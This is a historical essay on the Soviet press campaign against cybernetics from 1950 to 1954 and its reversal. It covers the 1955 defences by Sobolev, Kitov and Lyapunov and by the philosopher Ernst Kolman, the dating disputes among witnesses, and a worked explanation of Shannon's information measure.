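# Ernst Kolman and the End of the Soviet Campaign against Cybernetics, 1950–1958

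## The attack on cybernetics, 1950–1954

Between 1950 and 1954, Soviet newspapers, journals and a standard dictionary condemned cybernetics. In August 1955 *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"), the leading Soviet philosophical journal, printed two defences of it. Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Alexei Lyapunov, who all worked on military computing, wrote one. Ernst Kolman, a Marxist philosopher who had spent decades policing Soviet science for ideological error, wrote the other.

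### Wiener's book and the official philosophy

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named cybernetics in his 1948 book *Cybernetics, or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. He took the name from the Greek word for steersman. During the Second World War he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically, and had come to believe that living things and complex machines govern their behaviour in much the same way. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a controller receives information about a system's actual state and uses it to correct the system.

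The governor on a steam engine is an example. The engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged weights. If the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If it slows down, the weights drop and the valve opens again. This keeps the engine near a steady speed without anyone adjusting the valve. A human body that sweats or shivers to hold its temperature works the same way, as Kurek points out in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*.

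Soviet engineers knew regulators of this kind well. According to Krushanov's *Towards the History of Cybernetics in the USSR* (2021), most Soviet control specialists took the news of Wiener's science calmly because it looked like a foreign version of their own. But Wiener's claim covered much more than engines. He and his followers compared the brain with the digital computer, likening thinking to computation, memory to storage, and the neuron, which either fires or does not, to an on-off switch (Gerovitch, *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, 2001). They also saw feedback in society.

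This conflicted with dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, which held that matter is primary and that its higher forms, such as life and thought, obey laws not reducible to those of the lower forms. It therefore rejected both mechanicism, which reduced life, thought or society to mechanics, and idealism, which treated mind or ideas as prior to matter. Comparing a brain with a calculating machine looked like mechanicism almost by definition. A suspicious reader could also see idealism in Wiener's remark that "information is information, not matter or energy". Another difficulty was that Soviet philosophers already had an approved account of the brain in the work of Ivan Pavlov.

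### The hostile texts

The attack began with a reply to *Time* magazine, whose cover of 23 January 1950 showed the Harvard Mark III, a new American computer, in naval uniform with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Boris Agapov, the science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, published the reply, "Mark III, a Calculator", on 4 May. He mocked the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots. He placed Wiener among the "charlatans and obscurantists, whom capitalists substitute for genuine scientists", as translated in Peters's *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012). According to T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution* (2023), Agapov admitted to having "no details" about Wiener and never used the word cybernetics. He took his description of Wiener as ageing, stout and fond of cigars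 from the *Time* article.

Soviet libraries then took Wiener's book off their open shelves. Secret military libraries kept copies, and Kitov later read one of them. Dmitri Pospelov, a computer scientist who witnessed some of these events, writes in Pospelov and Fet's *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia* (1998) that the book went into the restricted stacks because it contradicted the doctrine that higher forms of matter cannot be reduced to lower ones. The removal would also have made it hard for anyone who wanted to join the attack to check what Wiener had written.

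In 1951 the attack passed from a journalist to scholars. A collection from the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*, condemned "semantic idealism", which its contributors described as the view that thinking is nothing more than operations with signs. They grouped Wiener with the philosophers Bertrand Russell, Alfred North Whitehead and Rudolf Carnap. They took their material on cybernetics from the 1949 volume of *ETC*, an American review of general semantics, not from Wiener's book.

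One of the contributors, the psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky, wrote the first article whose title attacked cybernetics by name, "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists", published in 1952, again in *Literaturnaya gazeta*. He called cybernetics a "modish pseudo-theory" that "philosophizing ignoramuses" had fabricated. The historian Slava Gerovitch writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that Yaroshevsky had not read Wiener either and took his arguments largely from Agapov, who by then sat on the newspaper's editorial board.

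The police had arrested Yaroshevsky in 1938 and tortured him into confessing to a terrorist plot, and the case against him stayed open until 1991. T-invariant nevertheless argues that he did not write under pressure. It cites remarks that one of his students recorded, and his decision to give up his Moscow posts and leave for Tajikistan when the authorities wanted him to denounce his teacher. He probably believed that the Americans were talking nonsense.

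Other writers followed him with titles such as "Cybernetics – an American Pseudoscience" and "The Science of Modern Slaveholders", both by the philosopher B. E. Bykhovsky, and "Cybernetics, or Longing for Mechanical Soldiers", by K. A. Gladkov. Historians put the total number of hostile texts at about ten, and Shilov and Kitov (2021) reprint eight in the memorial volume *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*.

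The most substantial attack, "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", appeared in the fifth issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1953, under the rubric "Criticism of Bourgeois Ideology". Its author signed as "Materialist". The article is the only Soviet attack known to quote Wiener's *Cybernetics* directly, and it also drew on the American computing writer Edmund Berkeley, the London professor John Young and a Glasgow anatomist.

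The fourth edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, edited by M. Rosenthal and P. Yudin, came last. It went to press on 26 January 1954 in 1.5 million copies. Its entry on cybernetics opens with the phrase "reactionary pseudoscience" and calls the field a form of modern mechanicism, an ideological weapon of imperialist reaction and a means of carrying out its war plans. The entry added little to earlier criticism, but the dictionary was a reference work with a large print run, so it reached far more people than a philosophical journal could.

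### The charges as arguments

Under the abuse there were three arguments, and they are not equally bad.

The philosophical objection was that cybernetics was "mechanicism turning into idealism". "Materialist" argued the first half of this with some care. Young had described the brain as a giant computer with 15 billion cells, while the largest machine yet built had 23,000 valves. "Materialist" objected that comparing the numbers hid a difference in kind. A computer regulates itself only through parts that people have designed, and only according to their settings, so, on this argument, we can learn nothing from it about how an organism regulates itself. "Materialist" said the same of a small self-steering machine built by Grey Walter, which moved at the sound of a whistle, approached a weak light and backed away from a strong one. Wiener thought that nothing prevented a machine from showing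 conditioned reflexes. "Materialist" replied that this was a mechanism responding to signals and had nothing in common with a human reflex.

The eighteenth-century French materialist La Mettrie had also compared man with a machine, and "Materialist" gave him credit for it, because in his day the comparison challenged the belief in divine forces in the body. But "Materialist" argued that two centuries later, with Pavlov's physiology available, the same comparison could only be a step backward.

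The step from mechanicism to idealism is much weaker. "Materialist" reasoned that cybernetics took one feature of knowledge, the working principles of the newest computers, and extended it to all of nature and society. Other critics argued more directly from Wiener's remark about information. As Gerovitch shows in his Nautilus essay, they stretched it into the claim that information had "nothing to do with matter or consciousness", and from there it was a "straight road toward open idealism and religion". Wiener had only declined to equate information with matter or energy. Together, the two charges let critics condemn almost any cybernetic claim, since they could call it mechanicism if it concerned machines and idealism if it concerned information.

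The social argument against cybernetics was that it served employers who wanted to get rid of their workers. Wiener had predicted that a second industrial revolution was "bound to devalue the human brain" as the first had devalued the human arm. Yaroshevsky read this as a wish, and wrote that "semanticists-cannibals" concluded from it that "a larger part of humanity must be exterminated". "Materialist" was milder but also suspected cyberneticists of wanting to divide people into a "thinking administration", whose work counted as creative, and ordinary workers, whom they equated with mechanisms. Wiener had in fact intended a warning about capitalism, and he called for "a society based on human values other than buying and selling". A Soviet propagandist who had read him could have used him as an ally, and defenders of cybernetics did present him that way in 1955.

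The charge that cybernetics served the American military had the best evidence. "Materialist" drew on Berkeley's account to list a Harvard laboratory that worked for the navy, a Pennsylvania laboratory that worked for the army, and Bell Telephone machines that had gone to government aeronautics and ballistics bodies. Agapov's guess from a magazine cover was also right, since the article inside, *Time*'s "The Thinking Machine", reported that the Mark III was built for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. But this evidence only showed who paid for American computers. Wiener had refused to take part in military research after Hiroshima, which the critics either did not know or did not mention. The Soviet Union was also using its own computers for military work.

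### Building computers during the attack

In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the Soviet government issued a secret decree that started two rival projects to build large high-speed computers. The Academy of Sciences was to build the BESM, and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction was to build the Strela. In Kiev, a group of 27 designers and technicians under Sergei Lebedev finished a smaller machine, the MESM, in December 1951. Mathematicians working on nuclear weapons and missiles soon travelled from Moscow to use it. The Strela was finished in 1953 and was immediately used for the same kind of work.

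Gerovitch attributes the contradiction to two orders that Soviet scientists had to obey at once. They had to "overtake and surpass" Western science and also "criticize and destroy" it. Computer specialists coped by treating the machine as a value-neutral technical device and talk of thinking machines as bourgeois philosophy, which they were happy to leave to the philosophers. The critics accepted this division. "Materialist" praised computers at length for their speed, their freedom from error and their value in designing factories and bridges, and noted that they were already in use in the Soviet Union. Critics could therefore condemn cybernetics in print without threatening any computer project, as long as everyone agreed that a computer was only a fast calculating machine.

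The agreement restricted the language scientists could use. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh asked for urgent measures to catch up with the Americans, who had 11 large computers in operation while the Soviet Union had three under construction. They were also careful to call comparisons between such machines and the brain "totally absurd". Researchers wrote "storage" for "memory" and "data" for "information", and a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid even the term "logical operations". Translators cut passages that compared people with machines. When Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, came out in Russian, its editor retitled it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and added a preface that denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science.

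It is harder to tell how much the attacks held back Soviet computing. T-invariant holds that they left particular technical projects alone but slowed down thinking about what computers might become. Gerovitch adds that specialists played down the use of computers in economics, sociology and biology to avoid trouble. Yet he gives at least as much weight to two causes unrelated to philosophy, namely that the military took nearly all the computer time and that secrecy kept everyone else out. Even without the campaign against cybernetics, a Soviet economist in 1953 would have had great difficulty getting access to a computer. Secrecy also delayed the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, which Fedor Maiorov submitted in 1949. He had compiled it entirely from open literature, but the censors held it up for two years, and the authorities then agreed to publish it only as a classified book.

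### How far anyone directed the attack

Historians disagree about whether anyone ordered this campaign. In Gerovitch's account, it mostly grew by itself. Party propagandists wanted more anti-American material, journalists had quotas to fill, and *Time* supplied a target. No authority commissioned Agapov's article, but other writers in the nervous Soviet press took it for a signal from above, and each went a little further than the last. Santos Junior (2023), in *Análise histórica sobre a evolução da cibernética na União Soviética*, likewise attributes the attacks more to misinformation than to planning, and finds no endorsement by the party leadership. He reports that Agapov and Yaroshevsky both later admitted that they had known almost nothing about cybernetics when they attacked it.

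In *Reefs of Myths*, Shilov (2014) accepts that only about ten publications attacked cybernetics, but argues that when the central ideological organs print such a verdict, it is a directive to everyone else. Pospelov takes a similar view and places the article by "Materialist" in a series of attacks, first on mathematical logic, in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1950, then on physiologists who departed from Pavlov, and then on cybernetics.

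Krushanov doubts that philosophers ran a campaign. He argues that after Stalin died in March 1953, his heirs were fighting over power, and a party apparatus trained to wait for orders had nobody to give them. He suspects that F. V. Konstantinov, who had become editor of *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952, published the "Materialist" article to mark his arrival, but no document supports this conjecture. The argument about Stalin's death is a good one for 1953 and 1954, but it does not apply to the earlier texts. The 1951 volume also came from the Institute of Philosophy, whose present-day successor employs Krushanov.

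Gerovitch and Shilov conflict less than they seem to, since one describes how the articles came about and the other how people read them. Readers could take a published article as an order even if nobody had commissioned it. The clearest case is the removal of Wiener's book, which some official had to decide on, apparently with no better authority than a newspaper column. In genetics, by contrast, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and his followers used ideology to destroy scientific rivals, and Stalin personally edited Lysenko's 1948 address. Soviet scientists had no such factional fight over cybernetics. Peters quotes the information theorist Ilia Novik, who recalled that philosophers berated it with "indifference and even fatigue", as one more "normal pseudo-science".

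There is very little evidence of Stalin's own attitude to cybernetics. Peters finds no direct evidence that he took part in the attack, but supposes that he disliked cybernetics as he disliked all "imperialist" sciences. Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Central Committee's science department in Stalin's last years, later recalled that Stalin "never opposed cybernetics" and did what he could to advance computer technology. Zhdanov had reasons to remember the leadership kindly, but his claim about computer technology fits the record, since the decree of January 1950 named the people responsible for each computer at Stalin's request. Stalin probably wanted the computers and gave little or no thought to the philosophy.

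According to one story, a computer engineer drafted the dictionary entry. She was Ekaterina Shkabara, Lebedev's deputy on the MESM, and she is said to have invited Lebedev to sign the entry and then sent it off. V. D. Pikhorovich tells the story in a 2016 book that Krushanov cites, but his source wished to remain unnamed and he does not vouch for it. The story is hearsay, but it is not absurd, because Kurek reports that Shkabara and another MESM engineer publicly denounced cybernetics while they were building the computer. Even if the story is true, Rosenthal and Yudin chose to print the entry.

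## The mathematicians' defence, 1951–1955

### Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev

Anatoly Kitov came across Wiener's book through his work. He was a military engineer, born in 1920, who had commanded anti-aircraft guns during the war and graduated from the Dzerzhinsky Artillery Academy in 1950 with a gold medal. The Ministry of Defence then made him its representative at SKB-245, the secret design bureau building the Strela. His job was to accept finished machines, so he read whatever he could find on computing, and the bureau's closed library held a copy of *Cybernetics*. In a 1996 interview, which Shilov and Kitov reprint, he recalled deciding that the book described a serious science and not a bourgeois pseudoscience. Krushanov points out that military men had easier access to restricted books than civilians, which helps to explain why so many of the first Soviet cyberneticists were officers.

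Kitov told Aleksei Lyapunov, who had taught him higher mathematics at the Artillery Academy. Lyapunov agreed with him and advised him to write an article explaining cybernetics. Kitov drafted it in the same closed library. Lyapunov then suggested bringing in Sergei Sobolev, and he and Kitov drove to Sobolev's dacha at Zvenigorod, west of Moscow. Sobolev studied the draft and agreed to sign it.

Sobolev's name protected the article in a way that neither of his co-authors' names could. According to Peters, he became the youngest corresponding member of the Academy of Sciences in 1933, at 25, and its youngest full member in 1939. He joined the party in 1940, and from 1943 he was deputy director of what became the Institute of Atomic Energy, where he worked on the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. The hostile articles had presented cybernetics as a tool of American militarists, a charge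 that would have been awkward to make against an article signed by a man who had helped build the Soviet bomb.

Nobody knows how much Sobolev wrote. Most of the testimony that Kitov was the main author comes from Kitov himself, his colleagues and a memorial volume his son co-edited, so it deserves some caution. But Peters accepts it, and the printed order of names at least fits the story about Sobolev, who is listed first although he would come last alphabetically.

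### The party's condition

Kitov and Lyapunov took the article to *Voprosy filosofii*, which Kitov remembered as one of the most active persecutors of cybernetics. To his surprise, the editors hardly argued and asked only that the authors get permission from the party's Central Committee. Peters suggests that the editors may have expected a refusal and wanted someone higher up to take the blame for it, or may have wanted a real debate. No record shows which explanation is right, but the request protected the editors in either case.

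The Central Committee's science department, on Staraya Square in Moscow, received the two men politely. As Kitov remembered it, the officials listened, asked questions and concluded that "it is necessary to change the relationship to cybernetics", but said that this could not happen overnight and that the authors should first give several public lectures. Dmitri Pospelov, in Pospelov and Fet, attributes this condition to the habits of the party apparatus. Senior officials in the 1950s never acted in their own name and always cited the opinion of the masses or of specialists. The lectures would therefore supply the scientific opinion the department needed to approve the article.

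Colleagues from the Ministry of Defence's new computing centre, which Kitov headed from May 1954, and from other military organisations joined in. *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov 1956), the Czech translation of the article, lists the places where the three men spoke, including the Academy's Energy Institute, the Steklov Mathematical Institute, the biology faculty of Moscow University, and the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Engineering, where Lebedev's team worked. They also thank the logician Sofia Yanovskaya, among others, for comments. *Voprosy filosofii* had attacked her in 1950 over her editions of foreign logic textbooks.

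Lyapunov's talk at the Energy Institute on 24 June 1954, "On the Use of Mathematical Machines for Logical Purposes", survives in transcript. He considered two tasks in which a machine might look intelligent: running the lifts in a tall building, and proving theorems in plane geometry, which no machine could yet do. He argued, and repeated several times, that the creative work in both belonged to the person who wrote the program.

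That spring Kitov, Lyapunov and the programmer Mikhail Shura-Bura had spoken to the Moscow Mathematical Society in a packed university hall. Kitov spoke first, in his army uniform. Vladimir Korolyuk, who attended as a graduate student, asks in *Rehabilitation of Cybernetics* who would have dared to contradict such a man. Kitov remembered the response to their campaign as favourable everywhere. But Pospelov remembered an evening in 1954, at the university's seminar on machine mathematics, when philosophers and biologists objected so hotly to Lyapunov that the organisers called two long breaks so people could settle some of their differences in private. Pospelov's memory is more believable, since in 1954 the standard philosophical dictionary still called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience.

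One much-quoted letter may not belong to this period. The physiologist P. I. Gulyaev wrote to Lyapunov that a lecture by Kitov in Leningrad on "27 December" had filled the hall and the corridor and dispelled the fear of cybernetics. Shilov and Kitov's volume dates the lecture to 1954 but the letter to 30 December 1955. Gulyaev gives the day without the year, so he was probably writing within a week of the lecture, which would make one of these dates wrong. He also mentions articles on cybernetics in the local newspapers, which would fit December 1955 better, when the defence had already appeared.

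### When it happened

Witnesses and historians disagree about the order of events. Gennady Mironov, who worked under Kitov from July 1954, dates both the reading of Wiener and the first draft to 1951. The journalist Yury Revich, whose short biography of Kitov Flores published in English in *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022), also dates the reading to 1951.

| Account | Kitov reads Wiener | Visit to the journal | Lectures |
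|---|---|---|---|
| Kitov, 1996 interview | 1952 | no date given | about a year |
| Mironov | 1951 | no date given | three years |
| Revich | 1951 | no date given | mid-1953 to 1955 |
| Peters | 1952 | 1952 | 1953 and 1954 |
| Pospelov | no date given | after the "Materialist" article of 1953 | about 18 months |

The one-year difference matters little, but Kitov's own date of 1952 for the reading is slightly preferable because he is the only first-hand witness. However, he was speaking more than forty years later, and either he or the journalist got the title of his first book wrong in the same interview.

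The date of the visit matters more, and the evidence favours late 1953 or early 1954. Peters probably mistook the year of the reading for the year of the visit, since the interview gives 1952 only for the reading. According to Pospelov, the editors had the finished text early in 1955. Counting back his 18 months from then gives autumn 1953, about when the "Materialist" article came out, and counting back Kitov's year gives early 1954. Mironov's three years would mean that the lectures began while Stalin was alive, but the earliest meeting that any of these witnesses dates was in spring 1954. If the journal's editors had learned in 1952 that the party wanted a change of attitude, it is also hard to see why they would have printed its longest attack on cybernetics a year later. Revich's date of mid-1953 could still be right if Kitov and Lyapunov had begun to lecture before anyone asked them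 to.

The printed article cannot be the draft of 1951 or 1952, because it cites later works. Its account of information cites a Russian translation of Shannon and a paper by the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, both from 1953, and elsewhere it cites a magazine article from 1955.

The later date makes the story less heroic, because Kitov and Lyapunov approached officials after Stalin's death, when those officials were ready to change course and wanted a respectable way to do it. But the two men acted before Kolman, who first lectured on cybernetics in late 1954, months after Lyapunov's talk at the Energy Institute.

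### Control and information

"Basic Features of Cybernetics", also translated as "The Main Features of Cybernetics", fills thirteen pages of the journal. Its three parts deal with the general scientific importance of cybernetics, with computers and the nervous system, and with applications. The paper describes cybernetics as a collection of "theories, hypotheses, and viewpoints" about control and communication in automatic machines and living organisms. It divides the subject into information theory, the theory of electronic computers and the theory of automatic control. Peters counts the word "theory" six times in the paper's definition and suggests that this was meant to set cybernetics apart from American pragmatism.

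They begin by drawing feedback as a closed loop, with control signals running from a regulator to the controlled object and feedback signals running back. In the simplest case, the regulator corrects the object in proportion to its distance from the desired position. The most complex case is the nervous system, in which the brain sends impulses to the muscles and the senses send back information about the position of the limbs.

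The signals need very little energy compared with what they control. A telephone call can stop a factory, summon a fire brigade or wish someone a happy holiday, and its effect does not depend on the energy it uses. The paper concludes that control has to be studied through information. It compares the concept of information with that of energy, which had let physicists treat all natural phenomena from one point of view and discard false theories such as phlogiston.

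The comparison needs a way of measuring information, and they take Shannon's. If a source can send any one of n equally likely messages, the amount of information in a message is

I = log n.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The toss of a coin gives log 2 = 1 unit. One message out of eight gives log 8 = 3 units, because three questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, will always identify it. The authors also explain why they use a logarithm and not n itself. Ten two-position relays can stand in 1,024 different arrangements and twenty relays in 1,048,576, but an engineer wants to say that twenty relays store twice as much as ten, and the logarithm gives 10 and 20. (The journal printed the name of the unit, the bit, as "bid", and Sobolev and colleagues have the same misprint in Czech.)

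Messages are usually not equally likely. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the average amount of information is the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the messages. Suppose a weather station reports "clear" half the time, "cloud" a quarter of the time, and "rain" and "snow" an eighth of the time each. Then

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 units.

Someone guessing the report would ask whether it was "clear", then, if necessary, "cloud", then "rain", and would need 1.75 questions on average. If all four reports were equally likely, the entropy H would be log₂ 4 = 2, the highest possible for four messages. If the station always reported "clear", H would be zero, because the report would remove no uncertainty. The entropies of two independent sources add up.

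Critics had argued that Wiener treated information as independent of matter. "The Main Features of Cybernetics" treats information as a quantity that engineers can calculate for a telephone line, a computer or a nerve, and does not address that criticism.

### Neurons, relays and the human brain

The second part contains the comparison the critics had most disliked. The authors explain that a computer follows a program of coded commands. It can choose its next step based on the results so far, and because it stores the commands as numbers, it can also alter its own program. All its work breaks down into choices between two values. The number 25, for example, becomes 11001 in binary, and a machine can carry out any operation on such numbers by combining two simple circuits, one for addition and one for multiplication. Physically, the machine is a set of relays that are either on or off.

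A neuron, they continue, is also either at rest or active. It becomes active when enough of the neighbouring cells connected to it fire within a very short time, though some connections inhibit it instead. It then passes the impulse on and cannot fire again for a brief period. They admit that this picture is very simplified, but conclude from it that an engineer could program a machine to respond to a signal more reliably the more often it came, and to lose the response if the signal stopped, much as animals acquire and lose conditioned reflexes. "Materialist" had denied that a machine could do this.

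They then list differences between the brain and the computer. The brain survives the loss of individual cells, while one failed component or contact can stop a computer. The brain's wiring is partly random in its details, while a machine's is fixed. People think in words, and the machine's command codes are a primitive substitute for them. Above all, the brain can create and can develop itself without limit. Machines, they write, "do not and certainly never will replace the human brain", any more than an excavator replaces hands.

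This was partly a political precaution, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's prediction that machines would carry out "more and more complex" processes of human thought. But Lyapunov's 1954 lecture shows that he had also thought the point through. The paper uses the same idea to make Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy seem harmless, taking him to mean that a machine's capacity to "think" comes from the program a human being puts into it. Peters finds in the quotation a hint that Wiener himself had dialectical materialism in mind. The paper's own comment is more modest, though it still makes Wiener sound more like Lyapunov than he was.

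The third part lists uses: machine translation, programs that write other programs, railway timetables, automatic factories and reading devices for the blind. It openly mentions military importance and cites a published design for aiming an aircraft's guns automatically. Critics had held such uses against American cybernetics, but the paper treats them as a reason for the Soviet Union to have its own.

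### The reply to the philosophers

The article leaves its answer to the campaign until the last page or so and names no opponent. It says that "some of our philosophers" made a serious mistake by rejecting a new field without studying it. Earlier, it remarks that talk of pseudoscience "often covers up simple ignorance in science".

They argue that modelling the nervous system with electronic devices is "profoundly materialistic", because if a physical device can reproduce a nervous process, the process needs no immaterial soul. This answers the charge of idealism well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of mechanicism, because "Materialist" had never doubted that the brain was material, only that we could learn anything about it from a machine. To answer that doubt, they offer an example. Engineers had built a device that read printed text aloud to the blind as tones, and found afterwards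 that its circuit resembled the connections in the part of the cortex that handles vision. One resemblance does not prove much, but it gave physiologists a reason to try the method. They also accept part of the objection, and call for a fight against "simplistic, mechanistic interpretations" of the analogy.

The mathematicians corrected the record on Wiener and presented him as a critic of capitalism, adding, as they more or less had to, that he failed to recognise the need for social revolution. They also stressed his doubts about applying cybernetics to society, where conditions rarely stay stable long enough for statistics to work. This was prudent. Kitov later explained that cybernetics, which claimed the same laws for machines, organisms and societies, looked like a competitor to dialectical and historical materialism, the universal science of official ideology. By quoting Wiener's caution,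 they left society to the philosophers, although they had already listed the planning of supply and production among the jobs for computers.

Their last argument is a conspiracy theory. They suggest that foreign reactionaries may have deliberately promoted an idealist version of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists and slow the field down in the Soviet Union. They offer no evidence for this far-fetched idea, but it was useful because it let the philosophers retreat as victims of an enemy trick rather than as ignoramuses. It also meant that anyone who went on attacking cybernetics might be doing the enemy's work. Readers might not accept this from three mathematicians, who had no authority to rule on what counted as materialism. The article printed directly after theirs was by Kolman, a philosopher who had spent much of his career making such rulings.

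## Kolman's lecture and article, 1954–1955

### Kolman's record

Ernst Kolman was born in Prague in 1892, studied at Charles University and came to Russia in 1915 as a prisoner of war. After the revolution he joined the Bolsheviks, and from 1923 he worked in the party apparatus in Moscow, where he watched scientists for political error. When the police arrested the mathematician Dmitri Egorov in 1930, Kolman replaced him as president of the Moscow Mathematical Society. In 1936 he started the campaign against Nikolai Luzin, another leader of the Moscow school of mathematics. Historians attribute to him the anonymous *Pravda* articles that denounced Luzin, partly for publishing abroad. Pospelov and Fet list others he accused, including the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the physicists Sergei Vavilov and Lev Landau. According to Peters, some of his victims called him the "dark angel". Kolman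 also defended Lysenko's biology.

This record made Kolman useful as a defender of cybernetics. Hardly anyone could accuse him of leniency toward bourgeois ideas, so editors had some protection when they printed his opinion that a Western science was compatible with materialism.

After the war Kolman ran propaganda for the Czechoslovak Communist Party, and in 1948 he criticised its leaders, Klement Gottwald and Rudolf Slánský. The Soviet authorities recalled him and imprisoned him. Peters writes of a labour camp, but the usual account is that he spent three years in the Lubyanka, the security police's Moscow prison, until Stalin died in March 1953. These dates do not quite fit, since a three-year imprisonment starting in 1948 would have ended in 1951, and one ending at Stalin's death would have started in 1950. Either way, he was in custody when Agapov's article opened the attack on cybernetics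 in May 1950, so he could not have contributed to the first articles against it. He was free by the time the "Materialist" article and the dictionary entry came out.

### The lecture of November 1954

The lecture is much less well documented than the article. The online encyclopaedia article *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union* places it in November 1954 at the Academy of Social Sciences, which belonged to the party's Central Committee. Peters places it at Moscow State University and quotes a passage that he took from the philosopher Gotthard Günther, who had it from a manuscript by Helmut Dahm. The passage matches the opening of the printed article almost sentence for sentence. Kolman may have reused his lecture, or someone along the way may have mistaken the article for the lecture. He may also have given the lecture at both institutions.

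The Academy of Social Sciences is the slightly more likely venue, and it would help to explain how the lecture reached *Voprosy filosofii*. Mark Rosenthal, the journal's deputy editor and one of the two editors of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, worked at the Academy. Kolman would have been speaking there to Rosenthal's colleagues and perhaps to Rosenthal himself.

Kolman wrote about the episode in "The Adventure of Cybernetics in the Soviet Union", which the journal *Minerva* published in September 1978. By then he was 85, had left the Communist Party and was living in Sweden, where he had asked for asylum in 1976. His memoirs, *We Should Not Have Lived That Way*, came out in Russian in 1982, three years after his death. In a line that Peters quotes from a later history, Kolman admits, without giving details, that he had judged even the most important facts "extremely incorrectly"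 and had been "sincerely deluded". Given his part in the Egorov and Luzin affairs, he had good reason to remember his defence of cybernetics warmly, so his account alone is weak evidence for how the audience received the lecture or how much courage it took. The article and the minutes of an editorial meeting are better evidence.

### The editors' meeting

The minutes of the meeting, which Pospelov and Fet print from the Lyapunov family's papers, are dated 26 May 1955. Both articles were discussed. Semenov, a member of the editorial staff, explained that the journal needed specialists to correct the "inaccuracies" it had committed by treating cybernetics as a pseudoscience. The mathematicians would supply the science and Kolman the philosophy. The editors had already decided to back down, so Kolman did not have to win over a hostile group at this meeting. Rosenthal, whose dictionary had contained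 the worst of those inaccuracies, chaired it.

Kolman praised the mathematicians' article and asked the journal to print it in the same issue as his own. Sobolev had read and commented on Kolman's text, so the two defences were not independent. Kolman also corrected the mathematicians' philosophy. They had quoted a claim that mathematics could describe feedback processes in organisms exactly, and he wanted to limit it to "the quantitative side" of those processes. He rejected a sentence that attributed the difference between thought and computation to the number of elements involved.

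Kolman was more cautious about Wiener than the authors were. He called this a "very delicate, political question", because Wiener's second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, contained veiled attacks on the Soviet Union as well as harsh criticism of America. He explained that Wiener, as a Jew, had given in to "certain moods" abroad between 1948 and 1950, presumably meaning the anger at Stalin's campaign against Jewish "cosmopolitans". Kolman, who came from a Jewish family himself, advised the authors to use Wiener's attacks on imperialism but not to overpraise him. Kitov wanted the passage on Wiener made stronger, and Rosenthal let it stand.

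Kolman made bolder claims about machines in answering the philosopher Pavel Kopnin than in anything he published. Kopnin doubted that a machine could judge whether its thoughts matched reality, set its own goals or reach a result no human had reached. Kolman replied that Kopnin did not know the subject and asked how he could talk about it. He said that people, too, know the outside world only through their senses, and that a machine that received information from a person could solve any problem and check the answer against that information.

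Later in the meeting, Kolman spoke more as he had in the past. Lyapunov complained that the journal had dismissed game theory, the mathematics of conflict between opponents who each choose a strategy. Kolman agreed that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on it was mathematically faultless and had practical value. But he called von Neumann a positivist, said that Morgenstern's allegiance to the Austrian economist Böhm-Bawerk "characterises him sufficiently", and described the book as advice to businessmen on how to cheat.

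### The argument from the enemy's budget

"What Is Cybernetics?" appeared in the fourth issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1955. Kolman's *Co je to kybernetika* (1956) is a free Czech translation of it. The translation omits a passage on entropy and refers readers to the mathematicians' article instead.

Kolman opens by saying that the "Materialist" article, a French article in *La Pensée* and a set of Polish dialogues were right to attack the advertising around cybernetics and the claim that it could replace psychology and the social sciences. They were wrong, in his view, only to overlook everything good in it. He grants that it is easy to call cybernetics a mystification, but argues that "our opponents" would hardly pay for institutes, congresses and special journals merely to discredit Pavlov, when idealist propaganda would do that more cheaply.

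Peters connects this with the habit, central to wartime cybernetics, of reasoning from a rational enemy's point of view. It was also an argument that a Soviet official could repeat to his superior. But it does not prove much, because spending shows only that somebody expects a practical return, and "Materialist" had never denied that computers were useful. Kolman himself says later that Western firms build some automata purely as advertising, so he knew that capitalists sometimes fund work with no scientific value.

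Kolman's other authority, the physicist Louis de Broglie, supports his case better. De Broglie had chaired a French conference on cybernetics in 1951. In an article the next year he criticised the field's ambitions in psychology and sociology but also set out its merits, and Kolman takes the same position.

### One form, many processes

Kolman defines cybernetics as a scientific theory of processes that differ in nature but share a quantitative form. He compares it to the theory of oscillations, which uses the same mathematics to describe a pendulum, a sound wave, an alternating current and an earthquake, although they are physically quite different. Nobody accuses physicists who use this mathematics of reducing sound to electricity. He also includes prices, citing a letter in which Marx told Engels that he hoped to find the main laws of economic crises by analysing rising and falling price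 curves.

This is probably the best argument in the article, because it answers the charge of mechanicism. Kolman grants the differences in kind but says the theory does not depend on them. The example from Marx also gave the best possible precedent for studying an economy mathematically, a subject the mathematicians had been careful to say little about.

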